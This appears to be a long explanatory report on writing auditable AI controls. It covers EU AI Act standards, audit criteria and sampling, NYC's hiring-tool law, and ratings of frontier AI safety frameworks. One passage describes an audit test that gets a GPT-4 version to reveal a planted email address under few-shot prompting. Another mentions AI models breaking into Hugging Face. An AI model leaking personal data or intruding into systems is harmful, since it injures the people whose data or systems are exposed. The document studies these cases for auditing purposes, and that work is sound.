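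2. Objective: the system should not reject qualified applicants because of their age.
3. Criterion: among qualified applicants, the rejection rates for people over and under 50 differ by at most two percentage points.
4. Measures: the employer tests the system on past applications and has a recruiter reread a sample of rejections each month.
5. Assessment: an assessor compares the results with the criterion and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

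This order makes an easy target harder to defend. Suppose the lax employer allows a gap of 20 points. It has already written that the need for protection is high, so the assessor can ask why such a large gap is acceptable. The employer could avoid the question by rating the need as low, but then it has to argue that losing a job opportunity hardly matters. If it chose the measures first and the target afterwards, it could set the target at whatever gap the system happened to achieve.

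Testing a target that is justified in writing depends on an assessor who knows enough to object and is independent enough to do so. If the assessor's employer can hire a more agreeable one next year, the justification may become a formality. These targets are also hard to compare, because each has its own argument. A minimum is better wherever people know enough to set one.

### How the EU fills in "appropriate"

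The EU's 2024 AI Act combines several of these techniques. For high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, it requires an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Lawmakers left the details to harmonised standards, technical documents that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the European Commission's request. A company may comply in other ways. But if it follows a standard whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, does not by itself create that presumption.

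A harmonised standard may still not specify an accuracy figure. The Act partly addresses this by requiring the provider to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics behind it, in the instructions for use. A provider that sets a weak target therefore has to disclose it to its customers.

The standards have taken longer than planned. The Commission requested them in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, but the first draft, on quality management, reached public consultation only in October 2025. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements, which were due to apply from August 2026. Under the proposal, the new start would depend on the availability of standards and other support, but would come no later than December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. A company preparing for these requirements should check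 the Official Journal for the dates now in force and for each standard it plans to rely on, because a standard creates a presumption of conformity only once its reference is published there.

For general-purpose models, the Act relies on a Code of Practice until harmonised standards exist. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the member states' AI Board endorsed it on 1 August, the day before the Act's duties for these models began to apply. The Commission gained the power to enforce those duties, including with fines, on 2 August 2026. The Code's safety and security chapter covers only models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs to this tier if its training takes more than 10^25 calculations. The Commission can change that threshold without a new law, which is useful because the number will probably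 become outdated.

The Code replaces some open-ended terms with numbers. The Act requires providers of these models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Under the Code, a first report is due within 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. These deadlines run from when the company learns of its model's involvement, so a company could still gain time by investigating slowly.

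The company sets other terms itself, defining risk tiers by what a model can do and explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. It could set lenient tiers, but it has to give its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. A company that doesn't sign avoids the Code's deadlines, but it still has to meet the Act's duties and show the Commission how it does so.

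## Why is a vaguely worded control hard to audit?

Either a regulator or the company may set the numbers in a control, but in both cases someone independent may later have to judge whether the company met it. Auditors have made such judgments in finance and computer security for decades. Their professional standards don't allow them to base a verdict on some kinds of wording, such as "ensure adequate oversight."

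### An audit from start to finish

Suppose a travel insurer uses an AI model to approve or reject claims. Its policy includes the control "A claims handler opens every rejection above £500 before the customer receives it." A bank that sells the insurance hires an outside auditor to check, and the audit has five steps:

1. Scope: the auditor and the insurer agree to cover the claims model from January to June.
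2. Criterion: they agree to judge the insurer against that sentence in its policy.
3. Evidence: the auditor gets a list of all 2,400 rejections above £500 and picks 80 at random. For each one, the auditor looks up when a handler opened the file and when the customer's letter went out.
4. Comparison: in 77 cases the handler opened the file first. In three, the letter went out first.
5. Verdict: the insurer did not fully meet the control. The auditor reports the three exceptions and, if possible, their cause.

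Now suppose the policy's only requirement is to "ensure adequate oversight of the claims model". The auditor can keep the same scope and collect the same 80 files, but the policy provides no standard for judging whether 77 out of 80 is adequate. These may also be the wrong files, since "oversight" could equally mean a quarterly meeting of directors.

### Five tests for a criterion

Accountants who check something other than a company's past finances often work under IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board. Before accepting a job, they have to determine whether the criteria are suitable, which includes five tests:

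| Test | What a suitable criterion does | "Ensure adequate oversight" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance | Produces a result that helps readers make decisions | Passes, at least on topic, since the bank does care about oversight |
| Completeness | Omits nothing that could reasonably affect those decisions | Fails: no overseer, no frequency, no power to stop the model |
| Reliability | Lets different auditors reach reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances | Fails: one auditor could accept a quarterly meeting while another insists on a handler for every rejection |
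| Neutrality | Produces a result free from bias | Doubtful: the insurer can decide what "adequate" means after seeing its own figures |
| Understandability | Produces a result that readers can understand | Fails: the bank can read "oversight was adequate" without learning what the auditor found |

ICAEW, the accountants' institute for England and Wales, refers to "similarly qualified practitioners" in its version of the reliability test. That condition may be hard to meet in AI, where one auditor may have trained as an accountant and another as a machine-learning engineer. The less their training overlaps, the more specific the criterion must be for them to reach consistent conclusions.

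The IAASB also states that "vague descriptions of expectations" are not suitable criteria. If the client can't supply better ones, the auditor must normally not accept the job as an assurance engagement. An auditor who discovers the problem later has to consider withdrawing, and one who stays has to give a qualified or adverse conclusion or decline to reach one.

The IAASB makes an exception for criteria in a law or regulation, which it presumes are suitable unless something indicates otherwise. This presumption covers the AI Act's "appropriate level of accuracy" but not the same words in a company's policy.

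### Design and operation

A control can fail because it was badly designed or because people didn't follow it, and auditors test for these separately. To test design effectiveness, the insurer's auditor would consider whether opening the file could reveal a wrong rejection. If the handler's screen shows the model's decision but none of the customer's documents, a handler could open all 2,400 files and catch no mistakes. The auditor would probably follow one or two claims through the whole process to check what the handler can see and change.

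Testing operating effectiveness takes more cases, spread over the whole period, because handlers who follow the rule in March may skip it in June, when claims pile up.

GAO's *Federal Information System Controls Audit Manual* (2026) has auditors also assess implementation, meaning whether the organisation has put the control in place. IAASB's rules for the more thorough kind of engagement require auditors to do more than ask the responsible staff when checking whether relevant controls have been implemented.

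GAO's *IRS Financial Reporting* (2026) reports that the US tax agency did not consistently remove access to some computer systems for employees on administrative leave. This looks like a failure of operation, since "consistently" suggests that staff removed access in some cases and missed others. An auditor could not have learned this from reading the policy.

A vaguely worded control, such as one requiring "adequate oversight", has too little detail about what staff must do. An auditor therefore can't judge whether it would work if followed as written, and nobody can show that staff departed from it during a given period.

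### How a vague control passes anyway

An audit of a vague control may still go ahead, especially if the auditor doesn't work under ISAE 3000. The company may then pass because the control is too vague for any evidence to show a failure. If the insurer's directors discussed the model once in six months, the insurer can call that adequate for a low-risk product. If handlers missed 40 rejections, it can point out that they opened the other 98%. The bank learns nothing from the verdict, because the insurer would have passed no matter what the files contained.

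A more conscientious auditor might supply the missing standard by deciding that "adequate" means opening at least 95% of the files in time. That threshold may be sensible, but the insurer didn't know about it while working, and next year's auditor may prefer 99%. The bank may never learn which figure the auditor used. The IAASB tries to prevent this by requiring that readers of the audit report have access to the criteria.

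Audit firms may be reluctant to publish all their thresholds because their methods are part of what they sell. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, show how their audit firm, Eticas, turns one named risk, the leaking of personal information, into a grade. The test puts an email address into a conversation and counts how often the model later reveals it. Applied to published benchmark results for a 2023 version of GPT-4, the method works like this:

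| Examples of disclosure shown to the model first | Address revealed | Severity (0 to 5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 1 |
| One | 51% | 4 |
| Three | 84% | 5 |

The highest severity determines the grade, which in this case is E, the worst. An average would have hidden that the model's good behaviour collapsed under light pressure. Severity 5 starts at a 60% disclosure rate, but at 30% for personal data that the model memorised in training, because users don't know that this data is exposed. Galdon Clavell and colleagues describe these thresholds as a first attempt.

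A reader who finds the 60% threshold too lenient can recalculate the grade. Readers can't do this for most other risks because Eticas publishes its definitions of the established risks but not their severity thresholds. An insurer with an E for one of those risks would have to trust Eticas's judgement or ask to see the thresholds.

A company can also get a clean result by narrowing the audit's scope. The insurer might offer an audit of something it can prove, such as whether all its managers finished a course on overseeing AI. IAASB allows an audit of just the part of a subject that has suitable criteria, though the report may need to say that it doesn't cover the rest. It also suggests that the auditor consider whether the company has left out more important activities with worse results. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that AI customers might mistake limited findings for a broader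 endorsement.

Lastly, documents can stand in for performance. One control in Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) reads, in full, "Establish security boundaries for agents." The auditor's five steps are to check that:

- the company's acceptable-use policy covers agents
- employees receive training
- the company has a documented process for approving agents
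- it monitors their use
- it requires suppliers to document what their agents can do.

Only the monitoring step concerns what agents do, and the auditor never tries to make an agent cross a boundary. A company with good paperwork might well pass even if its agent can read the payroll database.

Some controls in the same guidelines are easier to audit. One requires independent assessments "at least annually", so an auditor can check their frequency from the dates on the last two reports, though their quality is harder to check.

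### What software engineers learned about wording

Software engineers have a similar problem, because testers have to show that a finished program meets each of its requirements. The international standard for requirements, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, says they should be verifiable, meaning that somebody can prove the system meets them. It recommends avoiding subjective terms such as "user friendly", imprecise ones such as "significant", and loopholes such as "if possible" or "as appropriate".

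Engineers often choose a verification method (inspection, analysis, demonstration or test) when they write a requirement. If they can't think of one that would work, they know to rewrite the requirement before building anything. People who write AI controls could do the same by adding one sentence to each control on how an outsider would check it.

Software can find some weak wording. In the 1990s, a group at NASA built a tool that counted weak phrases in requirements, including "adequate", "as appropriate" and "timely". In *Rapid Quality Assurance with Requirements Smells*, Femmer, Méndez Fernández and colleagues (2017) tested a program that looks for the kinds of wording the ISO standard discourages. They ran it on requirements from three companies and a university. On average, 59% of its warnings were correct and it found 82% of the problems, with wide variation between cases.

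A company could run such a program over its AI policies in an afternoon, as long as someone sorted out the false alarms, which would be about four in ten warnings at that rate. But a word search is poor at detecting missing details. "Log the model's decisions" contains no weak words, yet it doesn't specify who can read the logs or how long the company keeps them.

### Splitting a control into statements

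SP 800-53A (NIST, 2022), the companion to NIST's catalogue of security controls, provides procedures for assessing those controls. Each procedure breaks a control into determination statements, which are short claims that an assessor finds to be true or not. NIST listed consistency between assessments as a basic aim of an earlier edition.

*Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) applies the same approach to organisations outside government that hold sensitive federal information. Assessors can examine documents and records, interview people, or test a mechanism or activity by running it under set conditions and comparing the actual result with the expected one.

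*AU*, an online copy of part of NIST's data, includes the procedure for AU-6, the log-review control whose blanks each organisation fills in. For a bank that wrote "daily" in the first blank, the statements and some possible evidence would be:

| Statement | Possible evidence |
| --- | --- |
| The bank has defined how often it reviews its logs | "Daily" in the security plan |
| It has defined the unusual activity it looks for | A list that includes, say, logins at 3 a.m. |
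| It has defined who receives the findings | A job title in the plan |
| Staff review the logs daily for that activity and its possible impact | Review reports for 30 random days; interviews with reviewers |
| Staff report their findings to that person | Messages or tickets with dates |
| Staff adjust the amount of review when credible information shows a change in risk | Security warnings the bank received, and what staff did next |

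In the approach Ross and Pillitteri describe, the assessor labels each finding "satisfied" or "other than satisfied", and can also use the second label when there isn't enough information to decide. If the bank lost its August reports, it can't get a "satisfied" by arguing that nobody has proved it skipped a review.

An overall audit result is easier to question when it is built from small, separate statements. GAO examined how the US Bureau of the Fiscal Service controlled Department of Government Efficiency staff's access to its systems, and found that the bureau had implemented five of 14 selected controls. A reader can ask about the other nine. GAO's ratings for whole groups of controls, such as "substantially implemented", are harder to interpret.

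Splitting a control into separate statements doesn't make its wording more precise, though, as with CSET's pairs of actions and subjects. One of Ross and Pillitteri's statements is that the organisation provides additional information in its log records "as needed", so the assessor still has to decide what information was needed. NIST's suggestions for AU-6 also consist entirely of documents to examine and people to interview, so an assessor could complete the procedure without planting a suspicious login to see whether anyone notices.

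### Two audits of the same month

Suppose an auditor examines the chatbot company's misuse monitoring for one month. The screening software raised about 30,000 alerts that month. For each alert, the software logged when it was raised, when an analyst opened it and what the analyst decided.

In one version of the audit, the criterion is the original wording, "monitor the deployed model for misuse and respond". The auditor confirms that the software ran all month, interviews two analysts and reads some case files. One auditor would pass the company because it clearly did some monitoring and responding. Another might notice that some alerts waited 20 hours, decide that this was far too slow for a chatbot that answers in seconds, and fail the company on the same log.

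In the other version, the company's contract with a large customer has a more specific control: "An analyst opens every alert within 24 hours and records a decision." The auditor takes the full list of alerts from the screening software, because a list of the analysts' cases would omit any alert they had ignored. The auditor then picks 60 alerts at random and finds that all of them have a decision and none is late.

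A sample can't prove that no alert was late, but it does limit how many are likely to have been. If 5% of all alerts had been late, the chance of finding none in a random 60 would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. The exact upper bound, by the formula used earlier for tests with no failures, is:

1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 0.049

The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the alerts were late, but that still means up to about 1,500 of the 30,000 alerts could have been late.

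A large practical advantage of the 24-hour wording is that the auditor could use a short program to compare all 30,000 pairs of times instead of only sampling 60 cases. The sample is still useful for finding things the program would miss. For instance, it might show that one analyst clears the queue by opening each alert and dismissing it two seconds later.

The contract covers "every alert", so if two of the 60 sampled alerts were late, the auditor can conclude without statistics that the company failed to meet it. This may seem harsh, because a company that was late with only 1% of its alerts would still have a 45% chance of having at least one late alert in a sample of 60.

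Auditors commonly allow for this by setting a tolerable error rate before the test. AccountingTools' *Attribute sampling definition* gives the example of a company that accepts a 3% failure rate in approving invoices and finds 5%, so the control has failed. If the chatbot company's contract tolerated 5% late alerts, two in 60 (3.3%) might look like a pass. But the upper bound is now much higher:

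| Alerts sampled | Late | Late in the sample | 95% upper bound for the month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 0 | 0% | 4.9% |
| 60 | 2 | 3.3% | 10.1% |
| 124 | 2 | 1.6% | 5.0% |

With two late alerts in a sample of 60, as many as 3,000 could have been late over the month, so the auditor can't say with 95% confidence that the company stayed within 5%. Checking another 64 alerts and finding no more late ones would bring the upper bound just below 5%. The auditor should decide whether to allow a larger sample before seeing any results, because a company that gets one only after a bad result has two chances to pass.

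The auditor would also look into the two cases. If both alerts arrived on a Saturday night and waited until Monday, the auditor should check the other weekend alerts. The company may have scheduled nobody for Sundays, which is a design fault, or the analyst on duty may not have turned up, which is an operating fault.

The company and its customer can still argue about whether 24 hours is fast enough, but they now do so when they sign the contract. Passing the audit also doesn't show how much misuse the detector misses, which needs a separate test.

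### What current AI audits certify

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews a company uses to run its AI work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes it as auditing whether management processes exist. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold accredited certificates that cover model development as well as products.

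A certifier might check that the chatbot company has assessed the risk of misuse, chosen a control, assigned responsibility for it and reviewed how it is working. This is useful because a company with no such process probably won't notice when its monitoring fails. But a company that reads alerts within three days could hold the same certificate as one that reads them within 15 minutes. Galdon Clavell and colleagues similarly complain that the AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001 offer limited guidance on breaking down a term like "fairness" into something an evaluator can measure.

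AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, includes technical tests of the product. AIUC, the company behind it, and the AICPA, the American accountants' body, recently announced an offering that pairs the certification with SOC 2. In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant reports on a service company's controls over matters such as security and privacy. A "type 1" report covers only the design of the controls at a given date, while "type 2" also covers how they operated over a period.

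Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance, reports that the joint offering includes quarterly retesting of agents and calls it a promising step. Quarterly tests are an improvement for products that change often, but a company that releases a new version every week would still release about 12 between tests.

A buyer should also ask how hard the testers tried. One AIUC-1 control is to prevent leaks of personal information, the same risk as in the Eticas example. In that example, the measured leak rate ranged from 0% to 84%, depending on how the tester prepared the model. A certificate for this control is therefore much more informative if it comes with the test method and the pass mark.

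AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, is a voluntary standard and checklist for outside evaluators, not AI companies. Evaluators can use it to show that they had a basic level of independence, access and transparency. According to Bodkin and colleagues, it covers access to AI systems, data and documentation, but doesn't require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who built the system. An evaluator can meet AEF-1 in full whether its findings about the product are good or bad.

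*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes AI assurance levels from AAL-1 (limited assurance) to AAL-4 (very high assurance). From AAL-2 upwards, auditors get months of deep access, examine governance, security and safety processes as well as the systems themselves, and can interview staff about how things work in practice. A higher level should give readers more confidence in the auditor's findings, but it doesn't make a vague criterion clearer.

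### Access, competence and independence

Some would object that attention to wording is misplaced, because a precise criterion is useless to an auditor who lacks access to the records, the expertise to understand them or independence from the client. The 24-hour control can easily fail in each of these ways. If the company deletes the late alerts from the spreadsheet it gives the auditor, the sample of 60 will contain none. An auditor who doesn't know that the software merges repeated alerts from one account may never find the ones lost that way. An auditor who helped design the monitoring, or who hopes to be rehired, has a reason to accept a poor excuse for the two late alerts.

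IAASB's standard supports part of this objection. Auditors may accept a job only if they have no reason to doubt their independence, their team has the right skills and they expect to get the evidence they need. The standard also requires suitable criteria, but under it a well-written policy cannot make up for missing records. Desai makes a similar point about the White House accord, which calls for outside assessors without defining who qualifies. She adds that technical evaluators and assurance professionals have different skills, and that neither group is automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

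The objection shows that clear criteria are not enough, but they still help when the auditor is inexpert or biased. Comparing two times takes less expertise than judging whether oversight was adequate, so more people can do it competently, and a second auditor with the same log can repeat the work. An auditor who wants to pass the company has to ignore a late alert that someone else may find. If the control only requires "adequate" oversight, the same auditor can pass the company without ignoring any evidence.

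For some controls, good access and skilled auditors may achieve more than sharper wording. Bodkin and colleagues worry that AI now writes so much of the code at leading AI companies that the people responsible may not understand it. A rule that a person must approve each change would be easy to audit, but people can approve what they haven't understood. They propose that independent auditors question the team about a piece of work, as examiners question a doctoral student, with no AI help allowed. If nobody on the team adequately understands some key part, development of that work would stop until they fix the problem.

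"Adequately understands" is vague, so two examiners could disagree about the same answers. Bodkin and colleagues reduce the problem by specifying how deeply the team must understand different parts of the work. The team needs a thorough grasp of the design, for example, but doesn't have to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, which the field understands poorly. They also allow appeals. A company that tried this could assign two examiners to grade some of the sessions separately, and it could publish how often they disagreed.

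## What happened when outsiders checked AI commitments?

Researchers and public auditors have checked several sets of AI commitments since 2023. They usually had far less access than an auditor would want, and worked mostly from careers pages, company websites and published policies. Some commitments were too vague to judge. Others were reasonably clear, but the responsible authority barely enforced them, or only the company could see the facts.

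### Bias audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers that use an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must test the tool every year for bias by race and sex. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023, with fines of up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

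Local Law 144's central calculation is clear. The auditor divides the share of each group that the tool selects by the share for the most-selected group. If a tool selects 120 of 300 men (40%) and 90 of 250 women (36%), the women's "impact ratio" is 0.36 ÷ 0.40, or 0.9. In US discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has still complied with this law.

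It is much harder to tell which employers the law covers. It applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, which the city's rules narrow to tools whose output is the only factor, counts for more than any other factor, or can overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds. Suppose the law covers a chain of shops because its tool's score gets 40% of the weight in its decisions, the interview 35% and the application form 25%. If the chain cuts the score to 34% and raises the interview to 36% and the form to 30%, the law no longer covers the tool, but applicants would see the same careers page.

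In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Wright and colleagues did not treat 18 out of 391 (below 5%) as the compliance rate, because the remaining employers may have had no tool covered by the law. The 18 audit reports would mean 9% compliance if 200 of the employers had a covered tool, and 90% if only 20 did. They called this result "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no documents can't tell whether the employer broke the law.

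Nearly all of the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion may explain the high ratios. An employer with a bad result could change the weights or decide that the law had never applied to it, and nobody outside the company would see the audit.

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved in these audits. They concluded that the law had not created an effective auditing system, partly because it didn't clearly define which tools it covered or who counted as an independent auditor. Auditors, software vendors and employers therefore worked out the definitions among themselves. Auditors also had trouble getting the data they needed.

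More exact wording would not have solved all of this. The test "counts for more than any other factor" is already fairly precise, but the employer applies it in private and doesn't have to disclose the result. A better fix might be a public declaration from every large employer, such as "we use no covered tool, because the interview always counts for more". The students could then have separated employers that claimed an exemption from those that had ignored the law, and an inspector could have asked some of those claiming an exemption for proof.

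The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, later examined how the city enforced the law and published the results in December 2025 as *Enforcement of Local Law 144*. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. The state's auditors also made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's helpline, and 75% did not reach the right department.

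The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They called these cases "potential" presumably because a website doesn't reveal how much weight an employer gives to a score. The definition alone can't explain such a large difference, and the department's review seems not to have been very thorough.

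The misrouted calls were purely an enforcement failure. Relying on complaints also suited this law poorly, because a candidate who never received a notice had no reason to suspect that a tool was involved. The scope rule made the law hard for outsiders to check, and with weak enforcement, the one body with the power to demand answers rarely used it.

### The promises of 2023

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models before release, share information about risks, protect model weights, help users recognise AI-generated content and report publicly on what their models could do.

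The scope of these promises was vague too. Where the July text mentions particular models, it covers only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and gives GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. It doesn't say how to measure overall power, so a company with a new model that was better at coding but worse at languages could have argued that the model was covered or that it wasn't.

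In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored all 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed about its behaviour. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%.

Writing such a rubric requires choices that the original text left open. If a company promises outside testing, the scorer has to decide whether one contractor testing one model is enough. A different team could reasonably choose a stricter rule and get lower scores. One of the paper's three main recommendations therefore addresses underspecified commitments. The other two address public transparency and AI supply chains, in which one company builds on another's model.

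The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored 0%, and the average across all 16 was 17%, so the other five must have averaged a little over 50%. The score measures public evidence, and companies have good reasons not to publish details of their defences, so a score of 0% doesn't mean a company had no security.

Vague wording is only a small part of the explanation. In the detailed text of this commitment, the companies agree to limit access to unreleased weights to people whose jobs require it. An auditor inside a company could test that in a day or two by comparing the access list with job descriptions. The companies also agree to run a "robust" programme to detect insider threats, which would be harder to judge. The researchers could not test either part because they had no access to the lists or the programmes.

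A public scorecard therefore can't reliably score weight security or information sharing. Two companies could exchange warnings every week without any public record of it. For these commitments, a zero means "no public evidence", which is a weaker finding than "not done". A commitment to publish something is much easier to check, since anyone can look for the publication.

High scores need the same caution. OpenAI's 83% was for disclosure, and a buyer would have been wrong to read it as a safety rating. In September 2026, as Duball recounts, the New York Times reported that staff concerns about the cybersecurity of OpenAI's models had gone unheeded months before those models broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. That report doesn't make the earlier disclosure score wrong.

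Wang and colleagues concluded that companies making public commitments should also disclose how they meet them, in a form that others can verify. For weight security, an outside auditor could check the defences in private and publish the verdict and the criteria, so the company would not need to publish the defences themselves.

### Rating twelve safety frameworks

After a summit in Seoul in 2024, 12 AI companies published safety frameworks, which describe how they intend to identify and control the most serious risks from their models. SaferAI, a research organisation, rated all 12 frameworks in December 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores each one against 65 weighted criteria. For each criterion, it gives a score, a supporting quotation, the reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a company that thinks a score is unfair can dispute how the specific passage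 was judged.

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best score achieved on each criterion would get 54% overall, which the evaluators called the "peer ceiling".

| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk governance (who decides, and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
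| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Individual companies' governance scores ranged from 7% to 49%. Governance has the widest gap between the median and the ceiling, although it should be among the easier parts to improve. Deciding who can veto a release, for example, requires no new science. The evaluators suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while parts of risk analysis may need methods that researchers are still developing.

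One governance criterion is whether a company has a dedicated executive risk officer. Anthropic scored 75% because its framework described a similar position, the Responsible Scaling Officer, in some detail. The officer's job was to reduce catastrophic risk, mainly by making sure that the company designed its policy well and followed it. Microsoft, Cohere and the Abu Dhabi company G42 each scored 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it properly. The other eight companies scored 0%, which was also the median.

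One risk analysis criterion is whether a company states its risk tolerance as a probability and a severity of harm. No company reached 25% on it. Many documents used terms such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. OpenAI's April 2025 framework was more specific about severity, defining severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. But it had no figure for how likely such harm could be before OpenAI would stop, so a one-in-a-thousand chance and a one-in-a-million chance could both have been consistent with the text.

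These two low scores have different causes. Most frameworks that score low on the risk officer omit the role, which a company could fix by appointing someone and describing the job. Low scores on risk tolerance more often come from vague wording, and fixing that takes difficult thinking. The overall percentage combines both problems, so it is a poor measure of how vague a framework is.

The clearest evidence about wording comes from how the frameworks treat major steps like pausing development. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for these steps, and it was unclear who would make the final decision. A company that only "may consider" a pause can comply by pausing, by carrying on after a short discussion, or arguably by doing nothing. The evaluators accept that such discretion may be pragmatic while the technology is so uncertain, but they conclude that the frameworks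 work better for a company's own planning than for outsiders trying to hold it to account.

The evaluators also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without clear justification. Outsiders can't easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat unless the company publishes a list of changes. Several companies measured their own risk relative to their competitors', which could let them all lower their standards together.

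The ratings have limits. They cover only documents, so a company that never mentions its powerful risk officer gets the same zero as a company without one. They record whether a commitment is present but not how good it is, and the evaluators acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgment. The evaluators also judged the companies by practices from aviation, nuclear power and other industries with decades of experience, using a scheme whose lead author, Siméon Campos, is one of the evaluators. Someone who thinks that scheme is too demanding for such a young field could discount the low absolute scores. This objection applies less to the comparison with the peer ceiling, because at least one company had already written down each of those commitments.

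### Laws that hold companies to their own frameworks

Before 2026, a US company that ignored its own safety framework risked little more than embarrassment. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has legally required large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework. These are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations.

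The law also addresses some of the gaps that the ratings exposed. A developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, so outsiders should be able to see why a commitment was dropped. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

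The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and a negligible share for the largest developers. A public finding that a company broke its safety promises might cost it more in lost customers.

SB 53 mostly leaves the content of a framework to the developer. The framework has to describe, among other things, how the company assesses whether its models could cause a catastrophe, which safeguards it applies and how it uses outside assessors, but the law doesn't set a level of performance for any of these. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that it is also legally unclear what counts as violating a framework.

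This could give lawyers a reason to remove details. Suppose the chatbot company promises in its framework that "an analyst opens every misuse alert within 24 hours." If analysts take 30 hours to open one over a weekend, the company has broken its framework and may owe a fine. If it promises only "appropriate monitoring", the same delay is probably lawful. California could counter this by requiring a number for certain items, as FedRAMP sets limits on some of the blanks in its controls.

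In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour for any model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were for models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

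An inspector could have tested either reading, but the sentence allowed both, and the company that wrote it got to explain which one it had meant. A regulator could reduce this problem by asking developers to resolve such ambiguities before a release, when they don't yet know which reading will favor them.

New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law, and became more so through changes Governor Kathy Hochul agreed before signing it in December 2025. It is due to apply from 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

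The Act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The office may matter more than the larger fines, since New York City's experience with hiring tools suggests that a disclosure law does little when the responsible department waits for complaints. It is not yet clear whether the office will have enough staff who understand frontier models.

### The accord of September 2026

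Federal policy has taken a voluntary route. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The text takes up one page, with a second page for signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

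- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks.
- An internal team checks that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

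This is a sensible structure. Many of the frameworks SaferAI rated lacked these kinds of checks, and seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors. A company that carried out all four layers well would fix some of the worst gaps in its governance.

The accord had no dates at first. The six signatories (with SpaceX now representing xAI, which it owns) agreed some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* and Stan give the details from the White House statement:

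| Commitment | Date | What the company still has to settle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 | How soon the controls themselves must work |
| Form an internal team | 31 December 2026 | Its size and skills, and whether it can delay a release |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | Who qualifies, what the auditor can see, and when the audit ends |
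| Have minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 | How demanding the minimum is |
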